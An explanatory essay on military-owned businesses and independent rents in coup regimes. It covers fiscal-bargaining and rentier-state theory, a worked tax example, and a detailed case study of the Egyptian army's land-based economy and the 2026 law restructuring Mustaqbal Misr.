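# Military business empires and independent rents in coup regimes

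## What are military businesses and independent rents?

A military business is a company, fund, foundation or land agency that an armed force owns or runs and that earns money in civilian markets. Armies have owned banks, supermarkets and steel mills, and in Cuba the army manages state firms in tourism and farming. In the early 1990s, the Honduran armed forces' pension fund bought a stake in the country's largest cement producer during a cut-price privatisation (Mani 2011, *Military Entrepreneurs*).

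Some of the armies that earn money this way have also seized power, and researchers ask whether the money changes what these rulers can do. A government funded by taxes needs a population that works and pays, but a ruler or army with its own income may need fewer people to cooperate.

### Coups and the regimes that follow them

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. The attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold Powell and Thyne concede is somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet plotters of 1991 failed by that rule because they deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days.

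Coup plotters must come from inside the state, so a popular uprising is not a coup, and Tanzania's army did not stage one when it drove Idi Amin out of Uganda in 1979. A power grab by a president who already holds office does not count either. The plotters do not have to be soldiers. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, led an attempt in 1962 that failed because too little of the army backed him.

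A coup regime is a government that came to power in a coup, including its later civilian form under the same leaders. Myanmar is a current example. Min Aung Hlaing led the 2021 coup and became president in April 2026, after a widely criticised election that an army-backed party dominated, according to *Myanmar's army-backed leader says he is reconsidering ASEAN relationship* (Ghoshal, 2026).

A junta is the group of officers that rules collectively after a coup, as in Peru between 1968 and 1980. Not every coup regime has one for long. *Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright, 2014) distinguishes government by a group of officers who can restrain their leader from government by a military strongman whom other officers cannot restrain. Augusto Pinochet stayed on active duty in Chile, so he controlled army promotions and retirements for 16 years and could shape a loyal force. Officers who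 rule as a group remove their leader more often than happens in other autocracies. It therefore matters whether money from an army's businesses reaches the ruler himself or the officers around him.

Geddes and colleagues also observe that officers mostly come from middle- and lower-middle-class families and are seldom rich when they take power, though some become rich afterwards. Once in office, they do not reliably serve the existing rich. Pinochet, for example, defended capitalism but pursued policies that most Chilean business owners opposed. An army may therefore have some distance from civilian elites before it owns any companies, so that distance cannot simply be attributed to its income.

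### Rent, and what "independent" means

Rent is income from controlling something scarce, such as land, a licence or a mineral deposit, beyond what is needed to keep it in use. Suppose a quarry costs 2 million dollars a year to run, including wages, machines and an ordinary return for the investor, but brings in 5 million because nobody else has a licence to dig. The remaining 3 million is rent.

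Military businesses often earn both rent and ordinary profit. The Honduran cement maker sells a real product, but it also regularly beats competitors to public works contracts, which Mani counts among the favours armies get from the state. The rent is whatever the firm earns because of who owns it rather than because of its cement.

Independent income is revenue that a ruler or army can collect without the consent or cooperation of most of the population. A royalty on exported oil is the clearest example, because foreigners pay it and a fairly small workforce produces the oil. A rentier state lives mainly on rents, usually from abroad, and taxes its own people little. The textbook example is Kuwait, which became a rentier state through oil, without a coup. Statistical studies often use a wider category, non-tax revenue, which covers all state income other than taxes. It includes resource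 royalties, foreign aid and the profits of state firms, even firms that earn no rent.

Money is off-budget when the army or another public body receives or spends it outside the state budget that a parliament or audit office can see. This makes the amounts hard to estimate even roughly. Mani notes that in Indonesia, even after an independent audit, official estimates of what the military earned from its own activities ranged from 25 to 50 percent of its budget.

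Independence from parliament is easy to confuse with independence from the population. When Mani writes of revenue "independent of government allocation", she means money that elected officials do not grant and so cannot withhold. An army with such revenue still depends on the public if the money comes from households that buy its cement, insurance and cars. Conversely, a ruler can collect oil money with little help from the population even if all of it passes through the budget in full view of parliament. The claim that business income frees rulers from their people requires independence from the population, but much of the writing on military business documents only independence from parliament.

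### Five sources of money

The simplest arrangement is a company that the army owns outright. Ecuador's armed forces have owned more than a dozen corporations since the 1970s, many unrelated to defence. The profits go into the defence budget with little transparency and no legislative review. Brömmelhörster and Paes (2003), in *The Military as an Economic Actor*, find that military-owned firms often pay less tax than civilian rivals, get easier access to infrastructure and use staff and equipment that the state provided for defence.

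A welfare or pension foundation, one step removed from the army, invests on behalf of soldiers and veterans and pays them benefits. Pakistan's defence ministry started the Fauji Foundation in 1954 to look after soldiers' welfare, and the foundation later developed its own enterprises (Carnegie Endowment 2016). *Entrepreneurial Officers* (Samhan 2019) describes Turkey's counterpart, OYAK (the Army Relief Institution), as one of the country's largest conglomerates, with stakes in defence electronics, metals, insurance and Renault's car business. Mani cites a valuation of $8 billion for OYAK.

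An army can also earn money without producing anything, by deciding who gets state land and public contracts. In a collection of essays on sixteen countries, the Carnegie Endowment contrasts the army as a business actor with the army as a "gatekeeper to wealth and power". Egypt's army is both, and its control of desert land is a form of gatekeeping. In Guatemala, officers acquired land in the north during the civil war and sometimes sold it later for oil and other extractive projects. Access to public tenders is now one of the Guatemalan military's main objectives.

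Resource revenue reaches armies through state firms. Ecuador's armed forces drew an annual royalty from the export profits of Petroecuador, the state oil company. In Algeria, where oil and gas dominate the economy, Samhan writes that the army jealously guards state control of the hydrocarbon company Sonatrach.

An armed force can also control a mine, a border crossing or a smuggling route and take a share of the proceeds. The Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group, did this with gold. Guatemalan officers oversaw the customs offices, and corruption networks linked to smuggling grew out of this. Former officers also sold logistical help to drug cartels. In the poorest cases, in central Africa, Brömmelhörster and Paes found soldiers trading illegally for themselves, rather than through an army enterprise, to supplement meagre pay.

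| Source of money | Who does the work | Who pays | Who can cut the money off | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that the army owns | Civilian employees and soldiers, under officers or hired managers | Customers at home, including state agencies | Customers who buy elsewhere; a government that withdraws tax breaks and contracts | The army as an institution; officers in management posts |
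| Welfare and pension foundations | Employees of the firms in which the foundation invests | Customers of those firms; in some funds, soldiers through contributions | Customers; a legislature that changes the foundation's legal privileges | Serving and retired soldiers, as benefits; officers, as salaried posts |
| Control of state land and contracts | Private builders and subcontractors | Land buyers, developers and the treasury | The ruler or government that assigns land and contracts | The army as an institution; individual officers who receive plots or fees |
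| Resource revenue through state firms | Oil and mine workers, engineers, foreign contractors | Mostly buyers abroad | Whoever sets the army's share by law or decree; foreign buyers and governments | The ruler first, then the army to the extent of its share |
| Mines or trade routes that an armed force holds | Miners, drivers, traders | Traders, smugglers, buyers abroad | A rival force; a neighbour that closes the border; foreign buyers | The commander of that force; individual officers |

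Every source of income in the table can be cut off, but by very different people. Army companies and foundations sell mostly to the domestic market, so their revenue falls when households grow poorer or stop buying. Income from oil and gold depends far less on the public and more on foreigners. Income from land and contracts depends on whoever signs the decrees. If the ruler signs them, he has leverage over his officers, because the army relies on him for the income that frees it from parliament.

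The legal power to end a payment may also have little effect in practice. The Ecuadorian royalty began under military rule in the 1970s and continued under civilian presidents until its mandate expired in 1999. Mani reports that its loss was one reason for the coup that then removed President Jamil Mahuad. Under his civilian successor, the armed forces secured $150 million in compensation.

### Milbus

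The best-known term for this field is "Milbus", which the Pakistani political scientist Ayesha Siddiqa coined in her book *Military Inc.* (2007). GSDRC, a research service at the University of Birmingham, summarises Milbus as military capital that personally benefits military personnel, especially officers, and is neither recorded in the defence budget nor part of it. Its largest component is business activity outside the state's normal accountability procedures.

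The term covers more than companies. At an event at the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, Siddiqa included the welfare foundations of the army, air force and navy, which have holdings in farming, cement, construction and an airline. She also included the land, jobs and influential corporate posts given to serving and retired officers and to civilians who benefit from the system.

Mani uses a different category, "military entrepreneurship", which covers only enterprises that directly benefit the military and in which commissioned officers act for the institution as formal owners, managers or stakeholders. She excludes illicit trade, and also hiring soldiers as guards unless that creates a new market. A farm that the state grants to a retired general is therefore Milbus but not military entrepreneurship, while the reverse is true of an army factory whose earnings all appear in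 the defence budget. Two honest estimates of the same army's economy can differ widely just because they use different definitions. Siddiqa's definition also assumes that the money serves officers personally, which needs to be established case by case for a foundation that pays ordinary soldiers' pensions.

### Why armies went into business

The most commonly cited reason armies go into business is lack of money. Brömmelhörster and Paes describe armies that turned to commerce to cover gaps in the defence budget, as in Indonesia, where the budget could not pay for an oversized security apparatus. Civilian leaders sometimes encouraged the practice. In the 1980s, China's leaders openly expected the army to earn part of its own budget.

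In some countries, armed forces first went into business to supply themselves. An army that cannot count on foreign arms, or a guerrilla force without a state behind it, has to produce or trade for what it needs. Samhan argues that the Algerian, Turkish and Indonesian armed forces first took up economic activity to secure a steady supply of war materiel, and that protecting their own privileges became the purpose later. Between the world wars, officers in Argentina and Brazil pioneered the national oil and steel companies because they wanted less dependence on foreign investment and a national base for arms production. Mani calls such armies industrialisers.

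Armies were drawn into ordinary finance through their pension funds. A fund that owes benefits to tens of thousands of veterans needs assets that pay a return. The military pension funds of El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua became important stakeholders in businesses from construction to banking.

Mani's "nation builders", among them the armies of Ecuador and Cuba, justified their economic role by claiming to develop the country and bring social benefits. The claim sometimes had substance. In much of Latin America the armed forces became professional organisations before most other state institutions developed, and politicians who wanted something done quickly turned to them. President Rafael Correa of Ecuador put the navy in charge of Petroecuador to stop corruption under civilian managers. Earlier, however, after defeat in a border conflict with Peru in 1981, Ecuador's officers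 concluded that running the state had damaged their ability to fight. They responded by expanding into farming projects in the Amazon.

That episode fits a wider pattern in which military businesses outlast the reason they were started. Brömmelhörster and Paes point out that armies are hard to shrink once a threat has passed, so governments find them other work, and that weak civilian control gives senior officers a further incentive to do business. A budget gap may explain why an army opened its first factory, but it is a weaker explanation for why the army still owns an insurance company forty years later.

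### Armies in business that never staged a coup

An army that owns companies is not necessarily about to seize the state. China's army built a vast network of businesses in the 1980s and 1990s and has never overthrown the government. Cuba's army runs much of the tourist trade under a regime that came to power through a revolution. Samhan's list of countries whose militaries have wide commercial interests includes the United States.

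Where coups and military businesses occur together, which comes first varies. Samhan counts five interventions during the Cold War in the three countries he studies (Algeria and Indonesia in 1965, Turkey in 1960, 1971 and 1980) and finds that all three armies expanded their business operations immediately after taking power. Across Latin America, many armies gave up government in the 1980s but kept their firms. Divestment, meaning the sale, transfer or closure of army-owned businesses, was extensive in only a handful of countries, notably Argentina in the 1990s.

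The Honduran armed forces bought into privatised state companies in the 1990s, before they overthrew President Manuel Zelaya in June 2009. Even in this case, the Carnegie Endowment essay on Central America attributes the coup to Zelaya's social reforms, his alliance with Venezuela and his attempt to hold a referendum on constitutional change. According to the essay, the civilian economic elite initiated his removal and the army carried it out.

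## Why would income of their own free rulers from the population?

People earn less and pay less of their income in taxes if their ruler treats them badly. The fourteenth-century historian Ibn Khaldun wrote in the *Muqaddimah* that a ruler can increase his finances only through taxes, and that taxes grow only if he treats people with property fairly, so that they have a reason to invest. He also recorded a Persian rule that a king must not trade, because his trading would push up prices.

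In the twentieth century, political scientists extended the argument to rulers who have other income. If the need for taxes makes a ruler treat people well, a ruler with oil, foreign aid or his own companies has less reason to do so.

### Fiscal bargaining

Fiscal bargaining is an exchange in which a ruler gives taxpayers some influence over policy, or some protection against himself, and they pay more willingly in return. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, modeled this exchange using the history of parliaments in Western Europe. They argue that a government in need of revenue may gain by deferring to the policy preferences of the people whose assets it wants to tax. Owners can get better terms when their assets are more mobile, so a merchant who can send his money to another port is in a stronger position than a farmer whose wealth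 is in land.

The bargain therefore does not include everyone. Bates and Lien conclude that particular parts of the private sector can gain control over policy, which they think explains both the origins and the limits of political democracy. So independent income mainly frees a ruler from people who could have withheld something, such as exporters, bankers and owners of movable wealth. Peasants who could neither hide their crops nor leave had less influence to lose.

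In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly (1985) describes how European rulers needed men, weapons and food to fight their rivals and took these from the people they controlled. When ordinary people resisted vigorously, rulers made concessions, including guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal. Until the sixteenth century, the English expected their kings to live on revenue from their own property and to levy taxes only for war. Royal estates were an early form of independent income, but they could not pay for the wars that followed. During the Napoleonic Wars, British taxes rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income.

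A ruler who does not want to make concessions can borrow, but this gives lenders power over him. In 1522, Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5 percent to fight Charles V. During the Fronde, the revolts of the mid-seventeenth century, the crown's failure to pay interest on its Paris bonds helped turn the city's bourgeoisie against it. By 1715, the royal debt had reached about 3 billion francs, roughly eighteen years of revenue.

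Tilly describes his essay as offering "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name", and he warns against predicting the future of poorer countries from Europe's past. One difference, he notes, is that twentieth-century states increasingly gave, lent or sold each other the means of war. An army that gets its weapons from the United States or the Soviet Union does not have to bargain with its own population for them.

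Other scholars doubt that taxation reliably produces concessions. The political scientist Mick Moore stresses that governments fully dependent on taxes may simply collect them by coercion. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, quotes the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in that region had led people to demand that governments account for their spending. Harsh taxes caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but not pressure for democracy. Boucoyannis (2015) suggests that demands for accountability are more likely to arise once a state already taxes effectively. If she is right, a weak regime that loses its independent income will not necessarily start to bargain.

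### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that an economy would have 100 units of taxable activity if there were no tax. At tax rate t, taxable activity falls to 100(1 − at), where a measures how readily people escape the tax by working less, hiding income or moving it abroad. Revenue is the rate times the activity, or 100t(1 − at). It rises with the tax rate at first, then falls once activity shrinks proportionally faster than the rate rises. Revenue peaks at t = 1/(2a), where it equals 100/(4a).

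For a ruler who makes no concessions, a = 3. His best tax rate is about 17 percent, which raises 8.3. If he grants taxpayers secure property and some control over spending, they hide less, so a falls to 1. He can then raise up to 25, at a rate of 50 percent.

Suppose a ruler needs 20 to pay for his army, police and administration. Without other money he has to concede, and a tax rate of about 28 percent will then bring in the 20. If he refuses, he raises only 8.3, so he needs about 11.7 in independent income.

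Now suppose his companies earn a profit of 12, of which 5 comes from contracts that his own treasury pays for. That 5 is tax money returning to him as profit, so only 7 is new. A full 12 in new income would have been enough, but his total is 15.3, and he must again concede or borrow.

| Ruler's situation | Most he can raise in taxes | New money from his own sources | Total | Compared with a need of 20 |
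|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concessions, no other income | 8.3 | 0 | 8.3 | 11.7 short |
| Concessions, no other income | 25 | 0 | 25 | 5 to spare |
| No concessions, 12 from buyers abroad | 8.3 | 12 | 20.3 | 0.3 to spare |
| No concessions, 12 in profits, of which his treasury pays 5 | 8.3 | 7 | 15.3 | 4.7 short |

The contracts can still matter to the army, because they may move 5 out of parliament's sight. The ruler would gain money only if the army's company did the work for less than an outside contractor, and the gain would be only the difference between the two prices.

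Even the remaining 7 counts in full only if it comes from outside the taxed economy. Overcharging households for cement, for example, works much like a tax on building. If the companies earn the 7 that way and taxable activity shrinks by the same amount, the most the ruler can raise in taxes falls from 8.3 to about 7.8.

How much income of his own a ruler needs also depends on his taxpayers. If they can easily move money abroad, so that a is 5 rather than 3, taxes without concessions bring in at most 5 and he needs 15 of his own. Bates and Lien describe this advantage of mobile assets.

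The ruler could also lower a through coercion instead of concessions. If spending 4 on inspectors and informers brought it down from 3 to 1, he would keep 21 of the 25 and could refuse every demand. The case for bargaining therefore assumes that coercion is expensive. It was expensive for the European monarchs Tilly describes, none of whom could afford a professional staff large and strong enough to reach down to ordinary citizens. A modern ruler who can deduct taxes from wages may find it much cheaper.

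### The rentier state

Ross credits the economist Hossein Mahdavy with giving the term "rentier state" its current meaning in a 1970 study of Iran. Mahdavy used it for a state that receives substantial rents from abroad. Early twentieth-century economists had applied the term to European states that lent money abroad.

Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, added that only a few people create the wealth, most people distribute or use it, and the government is its main recipient.

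The condition that rent must come from abroad matters most for military businesses. Beblawi argues that rent from inside the country is only a transfer within a productive economy, because somebody at home has to produce what the landlord collects. The 5 drops out of the worked example for the same reason. An army living on domestic sales of cement and insurance therefore does not make its country a rentier state, however large its profits. In Beblawi's terms, such an army is closer to a strong rentier class that lives off other people's production.

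The Arab oil states of the 1980s met all the conditions. Oil provided more than 90 percent of budget revenue and at least 95 percent of exports, yet no more than 2 to 3 percent of the labour force produced or distributed it. Rulers used part of the money to win support. In the early 1950s, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait began buying land from notable families at prices that had little to do with its market value, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates later did the same. Most citizens who wanted a government job got one. Beblawi thought that citizens who paid almost no taxes made far fewer demands for political participation.

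These rulers still had to deal with their populations, because they had to keep paying for acceptance that other governments obtained in other ways. But the money now went from the ruler to citizens instead of the other way around. A citizen who complains can therefore lose a salary or a land payment, without the option a taxpayer may have of withholding money.

Beblawi also calls some countries without much oil "semi-rentier". He cites an estimate that about 45 percent of Egypt's GDP came from oil, foreign aid, the Suez Canal, tourism and remittances from Egyptians working abroad. That figure overstates how independent the Egyptian government was. As Ross points out, remittances go at least initially to private people, not to the state. Tourism also fits badly, because Beblawi himself says that it does not make a country a rentier state if most of its people help earn the money.

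### Ross's rentier, repression and modernization effects

Political scientists still needed to explain how rent would keep a government unaccountable. Ross draws on case studies and older theories of development to distinguish three mechanisms, and finds at least tentative support for each in data on 113 countries.

His "rentier effect" covers the ways a government uses money to relieve political pressure. It can tax less, so that the public has less reason to demand representation. In Kuwait and Qatar, for example, the discovery of oil made governments less accountable to merchants. A government can also spend more on patronage, as Mexico's ruling party could during the oil boom of the 1970s. Finally, it can use its wealth to prevent social groups from forming independently of the state.

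Scholars disagree about how deliberately rulers weaken independent groups. Ross quotes Ruth First, who saw no consistent policy against a local business class in Libya, although the state's own ventures restricted that class's growth. But Kiren Chaudhry argued that Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s deliberately destroyed independent civil institutions and created others to serve their own aims. A large military conglomerate could weaken independent groups even if it earned the ruler little, because private builders who live on its subcontracts are unlikely to finance an opposition.

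Under the repression effect, people in a resource-rich country may want democracy as much as people elsewhere, but the government can spend more on internal security to suppress them. In the Republic of Congo, rising oil revenue in the 1990s let the government build up its armed forces and train a special presidential guard. Ross adds a less calculated reason for large armies in such countries. Mines and oil fields often lie where an ethnic or religious minority lives, and disputes over the proceeds may lead the government to expand its forces.

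The modernization effect does not require the ruler to do anything. In most countries, economic growth brings more schooling and moves people into specialised industrial and service jobs, where they get used to thinking for themselves and gain skills that employers cannot easily replace. Oil-based growth may raise incomes without changing people's work in this way, so they remain less able to press for democracy.

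Army companies should differ from oil in this respect, because a bank, a cement plant or a supermarket chain employs many people in industrial and service jobs. The modernization effect therefore gives little reason to expect such firms to hold democracy back. Ross's argument fits gold and gas better. It does not extend to farm exports, because they generate little rent, earn money mostly for private sellers and employ many people.

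Oil also does not appear to have the same effect everywhere. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbours.

### Revenue, work and armed force

A ruler depends on people for revenue, for work and for armed force. Rents remove only the dependence for revenue.

Rulers with their own income still need people to run the power stations, ports, hospitals and ministries. Gulf rulers met much of this need by hiring foreigners. Beblawi describes expatriates as the core of the productive workforce in the oil states, but outside the political community. As oil wealth increased in the 1970s, governments tightened the limits on expatriates' professional mobility and political integration. The rulers still depended on these workers, but the workers had no political rights they could use to press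 their demands.

This arrangement requires a lot of money per citizen. Egypt, which was sending its own workers to the Gulf, could not have staffed its economy this way. Military companies also need far more labour than an oil field to produce the same income. But a small workforce can still be powerful. If a few thousand technicians produce most of a government's revenue, a strike by them does more damage than one by a much larger number of shop assistants.

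A ruler can use rent to pay soldiers, but he cannot be sure that they will obey him. Tilly observes that no monarch could govern anything larger than a small city-state by his own armed force alone. European kings needed lords who brought their own troops, and those lords were rivals who might join an enemy. More recently, the shah of Iran spent much of the country's oil wealth on the military, but a revolution still overthrew him in 1979.

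Leaders of coup regimes have particular reason to fear their officers, who have already helped to remove one government. More money for the ruler also makes his office more attractive to them. A ruler who does not need taxpayers may still be unable to keep his officers loyal by paying them.

Officers can also take for themselves the income that was supposed to make the regime independent. Tilly discusses a model by the economic historian Frederic Lane, in which a government is a business that sells protection. If a prince spends 50 million on force and collects 75 million in taxes, he keeps 25 million. A single monarch would try to maximise that surplus. If the people who run the armed forces own the government, as in a junta, they will also raise its costs by paying themselves more. In the worked example, officers who see 12 coming in may push the regime's needs from 20 to 25. The independent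 income required then rises from 11.7 to 16.7, so the 12 is no longer enough.

### Weak taxation as a cause of rent-seeking

The main objection to the theory is that cause and effect may run the other way. A ruler who cannot tax effectively has the strongest reason to look for rents. In the example, the ruler who can raise only 8.3 in taxes needs companies or oil, while the one who has already conceded can raise 25 without them. A comparison of the two would show independent income alongside unaccountable government, even though the income had not caused it. Indonesia's army went into business when public finances were already weak.

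The usual way to measure oil dependence adds to the problem. Ross divides a country's fuel exports by its GDP, so $1 billion of oil exports counts as 20 percent in a $5 billion economy but 2 percent in a $50 billion one. Bad government that keeps the rest of the economy small therefore makes a country look more dependent on oil. Ross tries to reduce this risk by relating each country's political system to its oil exports five years earlier, but a five-year lag cannot rule out the influence of weaknesses that are decades old. When he controlled for lasting differences between countries, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

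Weak taxation and reliance on rents may well cause each other. A ruler who turned to rents because he could not tax may later use them to avoid the concessions that would have made taxation possible. The ruler in the example, who receives 12 from buyers abroad, can leave his tax system weak for as long as they keep paying.

Changes in income that the ruler did not choose are more informative than the size of the income. For example, in a study of Jordan that Ross cites, Laurie Brand argued that the fall in foreign aid and remittances in the 1980s led to greater pressure for political representation.

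## How does Egypt's military make its money?

Egypt's armed forces own factories, farms, hotels and petrol stations, but they probably earn more by controlling land and managing construction that private firms carry out. In *Egypt's Military Landlord Economy and its Limitations* (2026), Yezid Sayigh of the Carnegie Middle East Center calls this "landlord capitalism", which means earning rent from state land and assets under military management instead of producing goods. He also argues that the arrangement cannot last without constant money from abroad. If he is right, Egypt's rulers depend on foreign governments and lenders even where they do not have to bargain with their own taxpayers.

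### From factories and farms to national projects

The armed forces established the republic in the early 1950s and founded a defence industry in the same decade. In the mid-1970s, when Egypt liberalised its economy and turned to the West, offshoots of that industry began to manufacture for civilian buyers. Defence ministry agencies produced food and kit for the troops, and some also sold farm and industrial goods. Budget cuts in the mid-1980s and waves of privatisation in 1991 and the early 2000s gave officers more business opportunities.

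*Owners of the Republic* (Sayigh, 2019) describes the military economy of those decades as a protected but limited enclave. The best opportunities went to businessmen close to President Hosni Mubarak and his son Gamal. Still, senior officers came to see their businesses as an entitlement. In 2012, Major General Mahmoud Nasr, then assistant defence minister for finance, said that anyone who sought civilian control of them or demanded divestment "threatens Egypt's national security".

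In July 2013 the army overthrew Mohamed Morsi, the republic's first elected civilian president. His defence minister, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, won the presidency the next year. Sisi wanted roads, housing and revenue quickly, and he gave much of the work to the army. By Sayigh's count, military agencies managed 25 percent of publicly funded construction in 2013–2018 and 28 to 38 percent in 2019–2020. At first, these agencies rushed into the same sectors and duplicated each other's projects. Since about 2020, the most favoured agencies have concentrated on earning rent from land.

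The number of military companies has more than doubled since 2013. About three-quarters of them, including all those founded since 2013, produce only civilian goods and services, although officials long said such companies were a way to use spare capacity in plants and farms that served defence needs.

### The main bodies

| Body | Main activities | Main sources of income |
|---|---|---|
| National Service Projects Organization (NSPO) | Fuel stations, food, farming; a stake in the new capital | Sales, leases, rent |
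| Ministry of Military Production | About two dozen manufacturing companies | Government contracts, civilian sales |
| Arab Organization for Industrialization | Manufacturing, often by assembling foreign products under licence | Government contracts, joint ventures |
| Armed Forces' Engineering Authority | Managing the construction of roads, housing and new cities | Fees taken from project budgets |
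| Armed Forces Land Projects Agency | Urban land, including Nile moorings and islands in Cairo | Rent and the auction of leaseholds |
| Mustaqbal Misr ("Future of Egypt") | Reclaimed desert, wheat imports, rice exports, new cities | Farm leases, trade, property |

Several of these bodies can profit from one project, such as the New Administrative Capital, a city under construction east of Cairo. The defence ministry, through the Land Projects Agency and the NSPO, owns 51 percent of the company that manages the city. Private investors and the government ministries that move there pay rent to the company, so the army collects rent from the civilian government.

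Retired officers are a less visible part of the system. Thousands hold senior posts in ministries, local government and state firms, where they can influence contracts, licences and customs clearance. The army does not own those firms or their profits.

### How control becomes income

The state holds about 94 percent of Egypt's land, and the defence ministry is one of several bodies that must approve any civilian use of it. A hotel developer may need the army's permission to build on land the army does not own. Since 2016, Sisi has also designated most or all national highways, parts of both coasts and dozens of islands as strategic areas of military importance. The ministry can charge companies to open service stations or put up billboards in these areas. Investors can lease this land but not buy it, so the army keeps permanent control. The ministry also collects tolls at all quarries and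 mines.

Turning this land into income harms some residents and farmers. Sayigh cites an estimate by the urban researcher Omnia Khalil that 1.7 to 2.8 million people in Greater Cairo had lost their homes to redevelopment by 2024. In the countryside, military agencies can take over water supplies, and drainage from large reclamation schemes has pushed some small farmers off their land.

A 1998 law lets ministries, including the defence ministry, award contracts up to a certain value without competition, by "direct order". If the government classifies a construction project as "national", it can skip the tender and give the military agency the licensing powers that local authorities normally hold. In 2026 the cabinet used this classification to give the Engineering Authority a yacht marina project on the northwestern coast. Some army companies fill ministries' orders with imported goods.

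Private contractors do the building on most projects, while the army takes a management fee. Government and business insiders put the fee at 5 to 35 percent of a project's budget. The army publishes no scale, so outsiders cannot tell what it takes on a typical project. Contractors also carry much of the risk, and some finish at a loss, because the state does not revise budgets when the price of materials or foreign currency rises.

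The treasury pays these fees, so, like the contracts in the worked example, they add nothing to the regime's total revenue.

Tax exemptions also benefit the army at the treasury's expense. In 2023 Egypt formally ended them for civilian state enterprises but kept them for military entities. In July 2025 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) listed tax exemptions, prime land and cheap labour among the advantages of state- and military-owned firms, according to TimesLIVE's *IMF says Egypt makes mixed reform progress, cites state dominance of economy* (2025).

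Conscripts are the usual explanation for the cheap labour. An army that already feeds and houses young men can put them to work in a factory or on a farm for far less than a market wage, while taxpayers and the conscripts bear the cost. But there is little evidence of how much this is worth in Egypt. The IMF's list does not specify conscripts, and Sayigh does not include them among the five factors he thinks make landlord capitalism possible. Conscripts are also unlikely to explain the income from construction, where private contractors supply most of the labour.

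Military courts protect these arrangements. An investor in a business dispute with a military agency cannot take it to a civilian court, and depends on connections or bribes instead. Military agencies that have taken over farmland or fisheries from civilian authorities bring claims against their tenants in military courts. Since 2024, military courts have also been able to try civilians for crimes affecting the food supply. Sisi has brought the main audit agencies under his direct control and exempted the military from their oversight.

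State-owned banks, which hold about two-thirds of all bank assets, carry much of the financial risk. They underwrite projects and lend to developers building on land that military agencies manage. The New Urban Communities Authority, a civilian partner in many of these projects, reportedly owed two state banks 150 billion Egyptian pounds, about $3 billion, by late 2025. If homes do not sell and borrowers default, the treasury, not the military agencies, ultimately has to cover the banks' losses.

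### Why land agencies matter more than companies

About a hundred military companies sell goods and services to civilians, from food to household appliances, but Sayigh calls them a "residual" part of the military economy. Outside steel and cement, they have little influence on their markets, and their market shares are mostly modest or negligible. In 2019–2020, a quarter of the Ministry of Military Production's companies made a profit, a quarter lost money, and the rest broke even. The companies survive because they provide posts for senior officers and because the state gives them contracts and sometimes covers their losses.

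Sayigh infers from this that the companies together probably earn considerably less than the land agencies. He cannot demonstrate this from accounts because neither group publishes proper ones. The inference is still plausible because a company has to buy materials and pay workers before it makes any profit, whereas an agency can charge for permission to use land at little cost to itself.

But if the public pays for reclamation and a military agency collects the leases, the agency may profit even if the land never earns back what the state spent. Egypt's presidency put the cost of preparing 1 million feddans of desert for farming (a feddan is slightly more than an acre) at 8 billion pounds, while Sisi has given a figure of 200 to 250 billion for the same area. Neither figure includes a 500-kilometre water network, whose cost the government has not disclosed.

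The same problem affects new cities. By mid-2024, Egypt had 49 of them, mostly built under military management, with a combined population of only 1.7 million. New Alamein, a relatively popular town on the Mediterranean, is an estimated 20 percent occupied even in high season. Many buyers treat a flat as a way to protect savings from inflation, so the army can earn money from cities where few people live. That depends on buyers believing that prices will hold, and by mid-2026 demand for new homes showed signs of weakening. Prime coastal land is also limited.

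### Mustaqbal Misr and its new law

Mustaqbal Misr has grown faster than any other military agency under Sisi. It began as a desert farming project in 2017 and became an agency attached to the air force in 2022. Air force colonel Bahaa el-Ghannam runs it. The agency prepares desert land with the help of other state bodies, then leases it to private farming companies. Since 2024 it has also bought Egypt's imported wheat, and Sisi later gave it exclusive control of rice exports. It has taken over reclamation projects and fisheries from the NSPO, and it is building six new cities.

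The size of the Future of Egypt Authority is easy to overstate. Sayigh reports that it manages half of Egypt's cultivated land, a claim he traces to a media outlet affiliated with the intelligence service. According to The National's *El Sisi grants army-linked Future of Egypt Authority new powers* (2026), the agency had a mandate by May 2025 to reclaim about 1.89 million hectares, equal to nearly half the country's cultivated land, but the land it has been told to reclaim may still be desert.

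In July 2026, parliament considered a government bill to reorganise the agency and put it directly under the president. According to Al Manassa's *House approves Future of Egypt Authority bill* (2026), the Egyptian Initiative for Personal Rights, a human rights group, objected that one body would plan, license and allocate land while also investing in it. The agency could therefore set rules for its own competitors. Ghannam replied that the bill gave the agency no new jurisdiction over land controlled by other public bodies.

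The lower house passed the bill on 14 July after two days of debate. According to Ezz, in *Egypt's parliament formalises economic powers of military-linked body*, legislators had secured oversight by parliament and the state audit agency, and a limit on annual fee increases in the military-linked body's "development zones". Parliament would also have to approve those zones. One member, Atef al-Meghawry, complained that legislators had too little time to read the bill. He said exempting the body from ordinary laws for the sake of speed meant "issuing a death certificate for the government apparatus".

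Sisi ratified the bill, and it appeared in the official gazette on 27 July as Law 147 of 2026. It moves the agency from the defence ministry to the presidency within a year, a deadline the president can extend, according to Egyptian Streets' *El-Sisi Ratifies Law Restructuring Future of Egypt Authority* (2026). For three months, he could also turn land the agency already held into development zones by decree, so the requirement for parliamentary approval may apply only to other land. The National reported that the agency can absorb state land and companies within its zones, which is hard to reconcile with Ghannam's assurance.

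The law also created two funds. One, the Pyramids of the Nile Sovereign Fund, can invest at home and abroad, can acquire state assets by presidential decree, and has the same tax exemptions as Egypt's existing sovereign wealth fund. The other is supposed to spend investment returns on schools, health care, housing and infrastructure.

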